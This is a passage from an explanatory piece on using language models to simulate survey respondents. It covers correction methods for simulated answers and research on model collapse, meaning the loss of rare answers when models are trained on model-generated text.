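The row for SubPOP also qualifies the good results of Suh and colleagues. Most of the 86 percent comes from the calorie question, which is nothing like an opinion poll. But on the two opinion questions, which came from Pew's own panel, models trained on SubPOP were off by 45 and 33 percent, compared with 48 and 31 percent for prompts with demographic facts. Two questions can't overturn a result based on hundreds, but they show that training may improve the average without improving the particular question somebody cares about.

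Krsteski and colleagues found that, with 1,000 human answers to the calorie question, the error was lowest when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction. Researchers who use every answer for training have none left for correction, which requires answers from people the model hasn't learned from.

Estimates for subgroups can still be wrong when the overall estimate is correct. The same adjustment applies to everyone, so if a model overstates how much men eat and is nearly right about women, lowering both estimates makes the one for women worse. Krsteski and colleagues saw this in one of the seven groups they checked. The error rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women and fell for the other six groups. The correction also doesn't change the simulated answers themselves, which remain too uniform, with the wrong relationships between opinions. Each new question needs another human sample.

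Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, ask the model the same question many times and use human data to train a second program to relate the whole set of replies to what people say. A model that always answers 3 has the same average as one that splits its answers evenly between 1 and 5, but the two may need different corrections. The method reduced the error in predicting individuals by up to 71 percent, with the largest reduction on a test of school pupils. On two sets of survey questions, it reduced the error by 24 and 27 percent.

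### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, needs no human answers. The prompt asks for several replies, perhaps five, each with a probability, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one. Suppose an assistant almost always says that a certain voter supports a bill. If the prompt asks for the range of replies, the assistant might put support at 60 percent, opposition at 30 and no opinion at 10. Drawing repeatedly from those figures gives a simulated electorate that includes some opponents.

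Zhang and colleagues found that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompting. When they simulated conversations in which one person asks another for a charitable donation, the method also brought the amounts closer to what real participants gave.

But the added variety may not match the variety among people. A model that lists several answers tends to avoid repeats, as the assistants did with West and Potts's random numbers. An answer that isn't on the list can't be chosen, so the rarest opinions can still disappear. The stated probabilities are also only the model's estimates of how people would answer.

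Those beliefs can be inaccurate. Suh and colleagues compared their trained models with untrained ones, which they showed five examples of survey results and asked to write out the percentages for a new question. On the Pew questions, the distance from the human answers was 0.166 to 0.186, no better overall than the 0.178 from assuming that all options are equally popular. When the researchers read the probabilities directly from the same models, the distance was 0.138 to 0.173. These were base models from 2023 and 2024, and Suh and colleagues suspect that the required format partly caused the poor results, so a current assistant would probably do better.

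But Verasight's simulated poll was still far off on many questions, even though it used the stated probabilities of GPT-5.4, a current assistant, and so avoided the problem of sampling. Training requires human answers, and rectification requires them for each new question. Verbalized sampling can run without any, but then nobody knows whether an estimate such as 30 percent opposition is right.

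## How rare answers disappear when models are trained on model output

A sample of a language model's text may leave out answers that the model rarely gives, and a new model trained only on that sample then has no examples of them to learn from. Recursive training repeats this step. Developers train a first model on human text, a second on text generated by the first, a third on text generated by the second, and so on. In the purest version, only the first model is trained on any human text.

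Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this loop famous with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output has little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

They name three sources of error that can build up over the generations:

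- Statistical approximation error comes from training on a limited sample. It would disappear if the sample were infinite.
- Functional expressivity error occurs when a model can't represent the true distribution. If opinions form two separate bell curves, one on the left and one on the right, a model that can only draw a single bell curve will put many people in the empty middle.
- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may miss the best fit even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

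Shumailov and colleagues consider the statistical error the main one. It is also the easiest to calculate.

### Losing an answer by chance

Suppose 1 percent of people hold some view, and a model expresses it in 1 percent of its answers. The chance that none of 200 answers from the model expresses the view is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If that happens, and the next model learns by counting those answers and copying their shares, it will give the view a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can bring it back.

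Even if the answer appears, its share will drift. The 200 answers will include two copies on average, but they may well include only one. In that case, the next model gives the answer 0.5 percent of the time, and the chance of losing it in the following sample rises to 37 percent.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly this happens. The chance that an answer is still there after k generations is at least

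1 − exp(−λ/k)

where λ is the number of times it occurred in the original data. What protects an answer is therefore the number of copies. The table shows roughly how likely an answer that starts at 1 percent is to have disappeared, using a more exact version of the formula.

| Answers per generation | Copies at the start | Gone after 1 generation | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 13% | 71% | 92% |
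| 2,000 | 20 | almost never | 3% | 46% |
| 20,000 | 200 | almost never | almost never | less than 0.1% |

Suresh and colleagues also ran the loop with simple models that predict each word from the few before it, producing a million tokens of Wikipedia-like text in each generation. The number of different words that remained was close to their theory's prediction.

This process has no bias toward the majority. If you ran the whole loop thousands of times, the rare answer's average share would stay at 1 percent. But in 99 percent of runs the answer would eventually disappear, and in the other 1 percent it would become the only answer left.

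Unlike a model that only counts answers, a real language model gives some probability to sentences that were not in its training data, so a later model could in principle produce a lost answer again. It could also produce sentences that no person would say.

### A bell curve that narrows

Many survey answers lie on a scale, and the spread of opinion can shrink even if no single answer disappears. Suppose each generation draws n numbers from a bell curve and fits a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the sample most probable. The fitted variance uses distances from the sample's own mean. Because that mean is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is, the variance comes out slightly too small. On average, it is

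(1 − 1/n) × the previous variance

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99 percent of the variance on average. After 50 generations, 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, is left.

Statisticians routinely correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with the correction, because each generation multiplies it by a random factor. If the variance falls by half and then rises by half, 75 percent of it is left, even though the two factors average 1. A few runs with a very large variance keep the average across runs from falling, while the variance shrinks in nearly all the others.

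Without the correction, both effects occur. After 50 generations with n = 100, the variance averages 60 percent of the original across runs, but half of the runs have less than about 36 percent left. In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Ott (2025) strengthens several of these proofs and finds that the variance collapses unless the amount of data grows quickly enough or earlier data are kept.

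This process is slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations needed grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, n. With n = 100, a typical run takes about 230 generations for the standard deviation to fall to a tenth of its original value. With n = 10,000, it takes about 23,000, which is more generations of language models than anyone will train.

Even a training set with trillions of tokens may contain only a handful of comments opposing some obscure bill, and how soon that opinion could disappear depends more on the number of those comments than on the total size of the set.

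### Sampling that leaves out rare answers

The calculations so far assume that people sample from each model's probabilities without altering them. In practice, they often use a temperature below 1 or exclude the least likely tokens, which makes rare answers rarer with each generation of models. Larger samples don't prevent this loss, because it isn't due to chance.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each a single token, and every model learns the previous model's output perfectly. At a temperature of 0.9, an answer given 40 percent of the time falls to 24 percent in ten generations. An answer that starts at 10 percent falls to 0.2 percent, and one that starts at 1 percent falls to about two in a million.

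For a bell curve, sampling at temperature T multiplies the variance by T in each generation. At a temperature of 0.9, 35 percent of the variance is left after ten generations and 0.5 percent after fifty. With n = 100, chance alone would take hundreds of generations to reduce the variance to 0.5 percent. Top-p sampling can remove rare answers even faster. If p is 0.95 and an answer held by 1 percent of people is among the least likely 5 percent, it disappears in the first generation. If preference training has already narrowed an assistant's range of answers, training on its output will have a similar effect even at a temperature of 1.

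### The first experiments on text

The experiments that made model collapse well known used models that were small even for their time. Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and trained the model on them. They then had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, repeated the process for nine generations, and ran the whole experiment five times.

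They measured performance by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token, so a perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles reduced OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. In the generations trained only on model output, it rose again by 20 to 28 points. When 10 percent of the original data remained in every generation, performance became only slightly worse. (Those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the human text may not account for the whole difference.)

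More and more of the generated text consisted of sequences that were very likely under the first model, as one would expect if the tails were disappearing. But it also contained more sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about the architecture of medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage about churches, while the ninth generation wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Penalizing repetition did not help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

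The results depend heavily on how the models generated text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and outputs the most probable one at the end. Beam search doesn't sample and leaves out rare continuations by design, so the experiment is a poor test of their theory, in which rare events disappear mainly because samples are finite.

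Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) compared beam search with other methods in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They ran the loop on the same Wikipedia collection with two small models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). In the table, variety measures how little a text repeats its own phrases on a scale from 0 to 100, where human text scores 88.8.

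| Model | Method | Perplexity, generation 0 | Perplexity, generation 9 | Variety, generation 0 | Variety, generation 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Beam search | 29.3 | 78.1 | 16.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-2 | Temperature 0.9 | 29.2 | 44.6 | 87.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-2 | Temperature 1 | 29.3 | 58.6 | 94.9 | 99.8 |
| SmolLM2 | Beam search | 13.4 | 88.9 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| SmolLM2 | Temperature 0.9 | 13.4 | 23.7 | 83.0 | 24.4 |
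| SmolLM2 | Temperature 1 | 13.4 | 14.8 | 90.8 | 91.6 |

With beam search, the text was extremely repetitive before any model had trained on another model's output. Drayson and colleagues call the resulting collapse unrealistic and leave beam search out of their later experiments. At a temperature of 0.9, both models lost about 70 percent of their variety in nine generations, but SmolLM2 barely changed at a temperature of 1.

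At a temperature of 1, GPT-2's text instead became more varied than human text but largely incoherent, and its score for similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7 out of 100. A weaker model gives more probability to tokens that make no sense, and sampling at a temperature of 1 puts some of those tokens into the next generation's training data. This may be why GPT-2 did worse than SmolLM2, though two models are too few to tell.

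### Words, grammar and meaning

A model's output can lose variety in wording without losing variety in meaning, but variety in meaning matters more for simulating opinions. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) measured both. The researchers trained OPT-350M, a slightly larger model from the same family, on three tasks: summarizing news, completing the abstracts of scientific papers, and writing stories from short prompts. They trained the first model on human text. For each of the next five, they started with a fresh copy of OPT-350M and trained it only on the previous model's output.

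The study measured variety in wording as the share of three-word sequences that were distinct. For grammar, it diagrammed how the words in each sentence depend on one another and measured how much the diagrams differed. For meaning, it used the average distance between numerical representations of the sentences' meanings.

| Task | What varies | People | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
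| News summaries | Words | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Grammar | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | Words | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Grammar | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Words | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | Grammar | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | Meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

The variety of words fell on every task, but for stories, more than four-fifths of the drop had already appeared in the output of the first model, which was trained only on human text. The sampling settings probably explain much of this early drop. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 for stories. For news summaries they used 0.3 and 0.1, settings at which the model nearly always picks the most likely token.

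Guo and colleagues conclude that the decline is fastest on creative tasks, but their figures support this only in part. Between the first model and the sixth, the variety of words fell by 13 percent for stories, 28 percent for news summaries and 39 percent for abstracts. Stories lost the most variety in grammar, but only slightly more than news summaries. Each task also had its own sampling settings, so the differences may not come from the tasks themselves.

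The variety of meaning hardly changed, but this doesn't show that a model's opinions would stay varied. Every story answered a different prompt and every summary covered a different article, so the texts would have differed in meaning even if the model had only one way of treating each subject. Giving the model the same prompt many times would be a better test.

When Guo and colleagues cleaned the data by discarding the 20 percent of generated stories that a grammar filter rated lowest, variety fell faster, probably because such filters rate ordinary sentences higher.

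### Which human texts resist the shift

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, and each used only one or a few sources of human text. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) asked whether some kinds of text degrade less than others. They ran the loop for 20 generations, choosing one of four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for each generation. Unlike the purest version of the loop, theirs added some new human text in each generation.

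The researchers divided posts from Twitter and Reddit and paragraphs from Wikipedia into 800 clusters that differed in subject and style. Each cluster served as the human text for two chains. Synthetic text made up an eighth of the newly added text in one chain and a quarter in the other. The researchers then ran regressions across the 1,600 chains to find which properties of a cluster predicted how much the generated text declined in quality and in variety of meaning.

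| Property of the human text | What happened in chains with more of it |
|---|---|
| Variety of words | Larger losses of quality and variety |
| Concentration around one central topic | Larger losses of quality and variety |
| Length | Larger losses of quality |
| Quality, as rated by a language model | Smaller losses of quality and variety |
| Variety of meaning | Smaller losses of quality |

The result for the variety of words was the most consistent. Varied wording was associated with faster losses, and varied meaning with slower ones. Perhaps a small model can't learn many ways of saying the same thing from a few thousand posts, but the regressions don't show why. They also don't show that changing a property would change the outcome. When Kovač and colleagues sorted posts by quality and ran separate chains, better posts led to smaller losses of quality on Twitter but made little difference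 on Reddit.

In another experiment, each model learned from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia together and then wrote text in all three styles. The properties of one source almost never predicted what happened to text in the style of another. Only 3 of the 72 relationships between sources were statistically significant, about what chance would produce, compared with 18 of the 36 within a single source. If this also holds for large models, the range of opinions could narrow in the kind of text where synthetic data are common and stay wide elsewhere.

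The experiment closest to public opinion used US senators' tweets from 2021. Kovač and colleagues mixed left-wing and right-wing tweets in five proportions and had a language model rate the generated tweets from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). Over the generations, the tweets remained about politics, but those from both extremes became rarer and neutral ones became more common, while the share of moderately partisan tweets stayed about the same.

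The average became less partisan when the human tweets were strongly left-wing or right-wing, moved further left when they leaned slightly left, and crossed to the left when they leaned slightly right.

The sampling settings probably also contributed to the loss of extremes here. Kovač and colleagues used a high temperature of 1.5, but they excluded every token whose probability was less than a fifth of the most likely token's.

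### From small experiments to large systems

Small experiments can show that a mechanism exists and which choices make it stronger. Comparing SmolLM2's results at temperatures of 0.9 and 1 is informative because only the sampling method differed. The speed of collapse in such experiments is a much less reliable guide to large systems, and the software may account for some of that speed.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found with eight base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters that sharing a random seed across texts can make the same phrases recur in them. Sampling software picks tokens using random numbers, and researchers often set a seed, a starting value that makes those numbers reproducible. In vLLM, a popular program for running models, setting one seed for a batch gives every text in it the same random numbers. A token that gets a favorable number at the tenth position is then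 more likely to appear there in thousands of unrelated texts. The next model learns the resulting phrases, and reusing the seed favors them again.

Liu and Han trained StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own texts per generation. When they reused the same random seed, the share of four-word sequences that were distinct fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. With a new seed for each generation it ended at 0.955, and with a separate seed for each text it stayed at 0.999.

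Without the shared seed, five of the eight models changed only slowly. The other three became incoherent, and one of them eventually produced mostly brackets and punctuation. These three models' variety scores remained high because strings of nonsense rarely repeat each other, so counting only different phrases would not have revealed the problem.

At least one published experiment with a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, used a shared seed. In one generation of its released data, three-quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han don't know how much this affected that study's conclusions, and they didn't check which other reports of rapid collapse have the same problem. A shared seed can't explain the results of Shumailov and colleagues, who generated text with beam search, which uses no random numbers.

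Other differences between these experiments and large systems could make collapse look faster or slower than it would be in large systems. The experiments train on thousands of short texts instead of trillions of tokens, which exaggerates the role of chance. But most also start each generation from a model already trained on a large amount of human text, which probably slows collapse. The effect of model size is unclear. Drayson and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that larger models collapse more, so one can't assume that small models show the worst case. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily repeat their experiments with larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions.

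A single chain of models that learn from each other also differs from the web, where many models and people write at the same time and people choose which generated texts to publish. Kovač and colleagues used up to 20 models per generation, and the share of synthetic text still had much the same effect. They did not include people selecting or editing the output.

None of these experiments measured how often a rare answer came up when each generation of models was asked the same opinion question many times, as in the calculation with 200 answers. The experiment with the senators' tweets comes closest.

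## When repeated training on model output causes collapse and when it does not

Recursive training does the most damage when each model's output replaces all the earlier data. Developers rarely have a reason to do this, since old text doesn't disappear when new text comes out. If they keep the old text, the outcome depends on how much of it they use to train each new model and what is wrong with the synthetic text.

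### Replacing old data or adding to them

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which each model's output is added to a pool that still contains the human data. They worked out the difference for linear regression, which fits a line (or its equivalent in many dimensions) to noisy data.

Errors accumulate when each model is trained only on the previous model's answers. Suppose a first model estimates the average opinion from a group of people and is off by e₁. It then generates the same number of answers around its estimate, and by chance their average differs from that estimate by e₂. A second model trained only on those answers is off by e₁ + e₂, a third by e₁ + e₂ + e₃, and so on. The individual errors e₁, e₂, e₃ are independent and equally large on average, so a model's expected squared error grows in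 proportion to the number of generations.

If the data accumulate, the second model averages the human answers, which are off by e₁, with the first model's answers, which are off by e₁ + e₂. Its error is e₁ + e₂/2, and the third model's is e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. After n generations, the expected squared error is the first model's multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are.

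Part of the advantage might come from having more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore also considered replacing the old data with ever larger synthetic sets, each as big as the accumulated pool. The error then grows without limit, but only logarithmically. The table shows the expected squared error in each case, with the first model's error set to 1. The last column shows roughly what the same amount of human data would achieve.

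| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing sets | Accumulation | Human data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Accumulating data prevents collapse, but the extra synthetic data make the model worse. The hundredth model has a larger error than the first, despite having a hundred times as much data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), citing work by Kazdan and colleagues, similarly says that accumulating synthetic data leads to a worse model than training only on real data.

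Kazdan and colleagues also calculated what accumulation does to the spread of a bell curve in *Collapse or Thrive?*, a follow-up to the work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), which restates the result, the average variance settles at a share of the original equal to

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

where n is now the number of answers each generation adds. With n = 100, this is 98 percent. Under replacement, the variance averages 60 percent of the original after 50 generations and keeps falling.

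Rare answers are also much less likely to disappear under accumulation. Suppose 2 of 200 people give some answer. Under replacement, the answer has probably disappeared after ten generations. Under accumulation, every later model still trains on the two original copies. The answer's share will still drift, typically by about half a percentage point, mostly in the first few generations. Accumulation doesn't help with an answer that none of the 200 people gave.

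### A fixed training budget

Under accumulation, each model trains on the whole pool, so the hundredth needs a hundred times as much computation as the first. *Collapse or Thrive?* also considers a setting with fixed computation per model, in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a sample of constant size.

Each model can still miss a rare answer by chance, and may then never give it. But copies of that answer remain in the training pool, so a later model can learn it again. This is impossible when each model's output replaces the earlier data.

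How much the answers narrow depends on how fast the pool grows. In the bell curve example with n = 100, if each generation adds 100 answers to the pool, the variance settles at about 97 percent of the original on average, almost as good as training on the whole pool. If each generation doubles the pool, the human share halves each time and the variance keeps falling toward zero, about a quarter as fast as under replacement. So under a fixed budget, keeping the human data isn't enough to prevent collapse if the synthetic data grow this fast.

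### Stories and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested accumulation on small language models. They trained a new model from scratch in each generation on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. The table gives the loss, or average penalty per token, on stories the models hadn't seen.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 10, replacement |
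|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, at a temperature of 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | |

Replacing the data with growing synthetic sets raised the small GPT-2's loss to 2.18 by the fourth generation, so the amount of data explains only part of the difference.

Accumulation even lowered the loss slightly, which seems to contradict the table for linear regression. This is probably because a bigger pool means more training steps, and these models had not finished learning from the original stories. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a fifth of the stories, four generations of accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28. Training on the original stories three times lowered it to 1.99.

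The experiment also can't reveal much about the variety of human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories.

A test on photographs of faces is more informative about variety. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used them to train variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator. Under replacement, the models eventually generated essentially one face. Under accumulation, the error rose slowly and the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of somebody wearing them.

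This is a fairly close analogy for what can happen to a minority opinion. The error stays low and the model can still represent the rare feature, but it no longer produces it unprompted. The analogy is only suggestive because image generators and language models differ a lot, but this case does show that a bound on the average error doesn't guarantee that the tails are preserved. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that image models also shift from creating new images toward copying their training images, and that accumulation doesn't prevent this.

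### When 1 percent is already too much

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, also using linear regression. If even 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, they warn, adding more data can eventually stop helping. For large datasets, their formula for the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of examples, d is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, σ² is the noise in the data, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic data are from the truth. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second doesn't.

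Suppose σ² and c² are both 1, d is 1,000, and 10 percent of the data is synthetic, so the second term is 0.1², or 0.01. Going from 10 million examples to a billion then lowers the error by about 1 percent, compared with 99 percent if all the data were real. Giving the synthetic data less weight helps only if the weight goes to zero as the dataset grows, which amounts to discarding it.

With a synthetic share of 1 percent, the second term is a ten-thousandth of c² and matters only once there are about 10 million examples. Synthetic data at that share can still stop progress, but only when the error is already very low, which makes the headline less alarming.

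The two papers don't contradict each other, because they ask different questions about different kinds of synthetic data.

| | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Dohmatob and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generations of synthetic data | Many | One |
| Synthetic share | Rises toward 100 percent | Fixed |
| What is wrong with the synthetic data | Chance errors, smaller in larger samples | A systematic error that stays the same size |
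| What counts as success | The error stays below a limit | The error keeps falling as data are added |

Accumulation also fails by the standard of Dohmatob and colleagues, because its error never falls. Gerstgrasser and colleagues only require the error to stay bounded, which it does when 1 percent of the data is synthetic, so that share is harmless by their standard.

When models simulate people, the kind of error matters most. Nearly all assistants name the oak when asked for a tree. This error is systematic, so *Strong Model Collapse* describes their text better than the calculation with e₁ and e₂ does.

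But linear regression exaggerates the harm, because a linear model has to fit a single line to all its data, so a biased source distorts the fit everywhere. A language model can learn different patterns for product descriptions and angry forum posts. Kovač and colleagues found that the properties of one source of text almost never affected what happened to another, which suggests that the damage may be partly confined to the biased source.

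Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data broadly, as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. Under this definition, Wikipedia is synthetic data for a model tested on tweets. Developers routinely mix such sources, and their models have kept improving.

Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of stories written by the language model Mixtral and GPT-2's imitations of them. Even a moderate share of imitations made the models improve more slowly as training data was added. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not reach that point.

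### The dispute over the word

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) count eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature, some of which conflict. They argue that many of the best-known papers unrealistically assume that developers delete all earlier data after each generation, and that developers' ordinary practices avoid the most widely feared scenarios.

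Whether a result counts as collapse depends on the definition. Accumulating data in linear regression causes collapse if the word means error above the first model's, or that more data no longer help, but not if it means error that grows without limit. The faces without glasses would count as early collapse for Shumailov and colleagues, who define that stage by the loss of the distribution's tails, even though the image model's error stayed fairly low.

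Researchers have even disagreed about how to read a single graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on a fixed set of real photographs plus a growing set of synthetic ones, and concluded that the real photographs only delay an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same curve as showing that the error levels off. Both readings are partly right, because the error rose and then more or less stopped rising.

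Schaeffer also co-wrote *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so the complaint about definitions comes from one side of the dispute, but it is fair. For simulated respondents, the useful definition of collapse is the loss of rare answers, but most of the reassuring results are about average error.

### Larger models

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of pure self-training covered here. It used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models. In each of three rounds, each model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its training on them. Unlike the experiments on stories, this one never retrained the models from scratch, so they kept much of what they had learned from the original data.

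Performance declined a little. After three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard tests had fallen from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how the researchers prompted it to write. The 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original training text rose by 5 to 9 percent. As a control, the researchers continued training on a billion tokens from an existing collection instead. This raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3, so the decline came from the synthetic text rather than the extra training.

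Nakamura and colleagues call this model collapse and consider it inherent to naive self-training. "Collapse" is a strong word for a loss of one or two points, and three rounds are too few to show whether the decline would continue. Some evidence suggests it might. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote without a prompt, GPT-4o preferred the original text to the model's in 86 percent of comparisons in the first round and 98 percent in the third.

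The variety of the synthetic texts showed no consistent relationship with how well the model did on tests afterwards. Those tests mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and reading, and a model could stop producing any unusual opinions about abortion and still answer science questions correctly. The result therefore doesn't show that variety is unimportant for simulating people.

Developers usually ask a model for particular kinds of synthetic text instead of letting it generate text freely. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of text generated by Mistral 7B: web pages rewritten in a clearer style or as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web.

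| Training data | Loss on a range of mostly human-written text |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No better than web pages |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web pages | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse than web pages |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web pages | Worse than web pages |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web pages | Better than web pages after about 20 billion tokens |

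A synthetic share of a third clearly didn't stop progress at this scale. The comparison makes the synthetic text look somewhat better than it is, because the web pages were unfiltered and rewriting them did some of the filtering. But the difference between the two kinds of synthetic text makes sense, because a rewritten page keeps the content a person wrote, while the model has to supply almost all of a textbook chapter.

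Kang and colleagues trained only one generation of models on each kind of text, so their result doesn't show what repeated rewriting would do. They again measured average loss. Rewriting a furious comment in the style of Wikipedia might well preserve its position on a bill but remove everything that made it sound like an angry person, which would make it worse training data for a user simulator.

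### Filters and a little human data

Another way to stop errors from building up is to have a verifier discard bad generated texts. This works only if the verifier has information that the model lacks. Nakamura and colleagues tested a filter without such information. They had the 7-billion-parameter model generate three times as much text as they needed, and kept the third that was most, moderately or least predictable to the model. None of the three models trained on these selections beat the original. The team suspects that reported successes in self-improvement come from the knowledge people put into the process, such as carefully designed prompts and checks.

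A program that checks math answers provides this kind of knowledge. Opinions have no correct answer to check, and a verifier that only rates quality could make the narrowing worse. Suppose 10 percent of generated answers express an unusual view, and the verifier accepts 60 percent of those but 90 percent of the rest because they read more smoothly. The unusual view then makes up 6.9 percent of the accepted answers. If each new model learns those proportions and the same verifier checks its output, the share falls to 1.4 percent after five rounds of checking.

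Training on text from several different models might also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues this, building on the small-model experiment of Shumailov and colleagues. But the models have to contain different knowledge, and 105 models that nearly all name the same tree provide less diversity than one would expect from that many models.

Caswell (2026), in the Tom's Guide article *The internet is full of AI slop*, reported that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse. Jangjoo (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, gives a similar mathematical result for exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes bell curves and coin tosses. If such a model learns only from its own output, it ends up in a state it can't leave, such as a coin that always lands heads. A single data point from the true source can be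 enough to prevent this.

A model that avoids permanent collapse can still be very inaccurate. Suppose 30 percent of people say yes to a question, and each model learns from 99 of the previous model's answers plus one new answer from a real person. The model's share of yes answers can't stay at 0 or 100 percent forever, because a person will eventually give the other answer. But in the long run, that share will typically be 27 points away from the true 30 percent. With ten new human answers in every hundred, the typical error is still about 10 points. A poll of 100 real people would typically be off by less than 5.

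Changing the training procedure can also delay collapse. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes a study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* whose method let models train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse. *ForTIFAI* (2025) explains the method, called truncated cross-entropy. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they generated than to unfamiliar text, so the method ignores every token whose probability is above some threshold and concentrates training on the less predictable ones.

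This should slow the loss of tails, but it overstates rare opinions. Say 95 percent of people give one answer, 5 percent give another, and the threshold is 0.9. Whenever the model's probability for the common answer goes above 0.9, only the rare answer still affects training, which pushes the probability back down. The model will settle near 90 and 10 percent, doubling the rare answer's share. The method also can't recover an answer that is already missing from the data.

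### Falling loss at the leading companies

New models keep achieving lower loss on text they haven't seen, which should not happen if model-written text on the web were degrading them across the board. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed the figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A curve published for Anthropic's models also falls over time (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

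Public data provides similar evidence. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's best-known methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. The newer collections presumably contain more model-written text, yet they train better models. But their creators also got better at selecting and cleaning text, so model-written text could still be doing some harm that these improvements outweigh.

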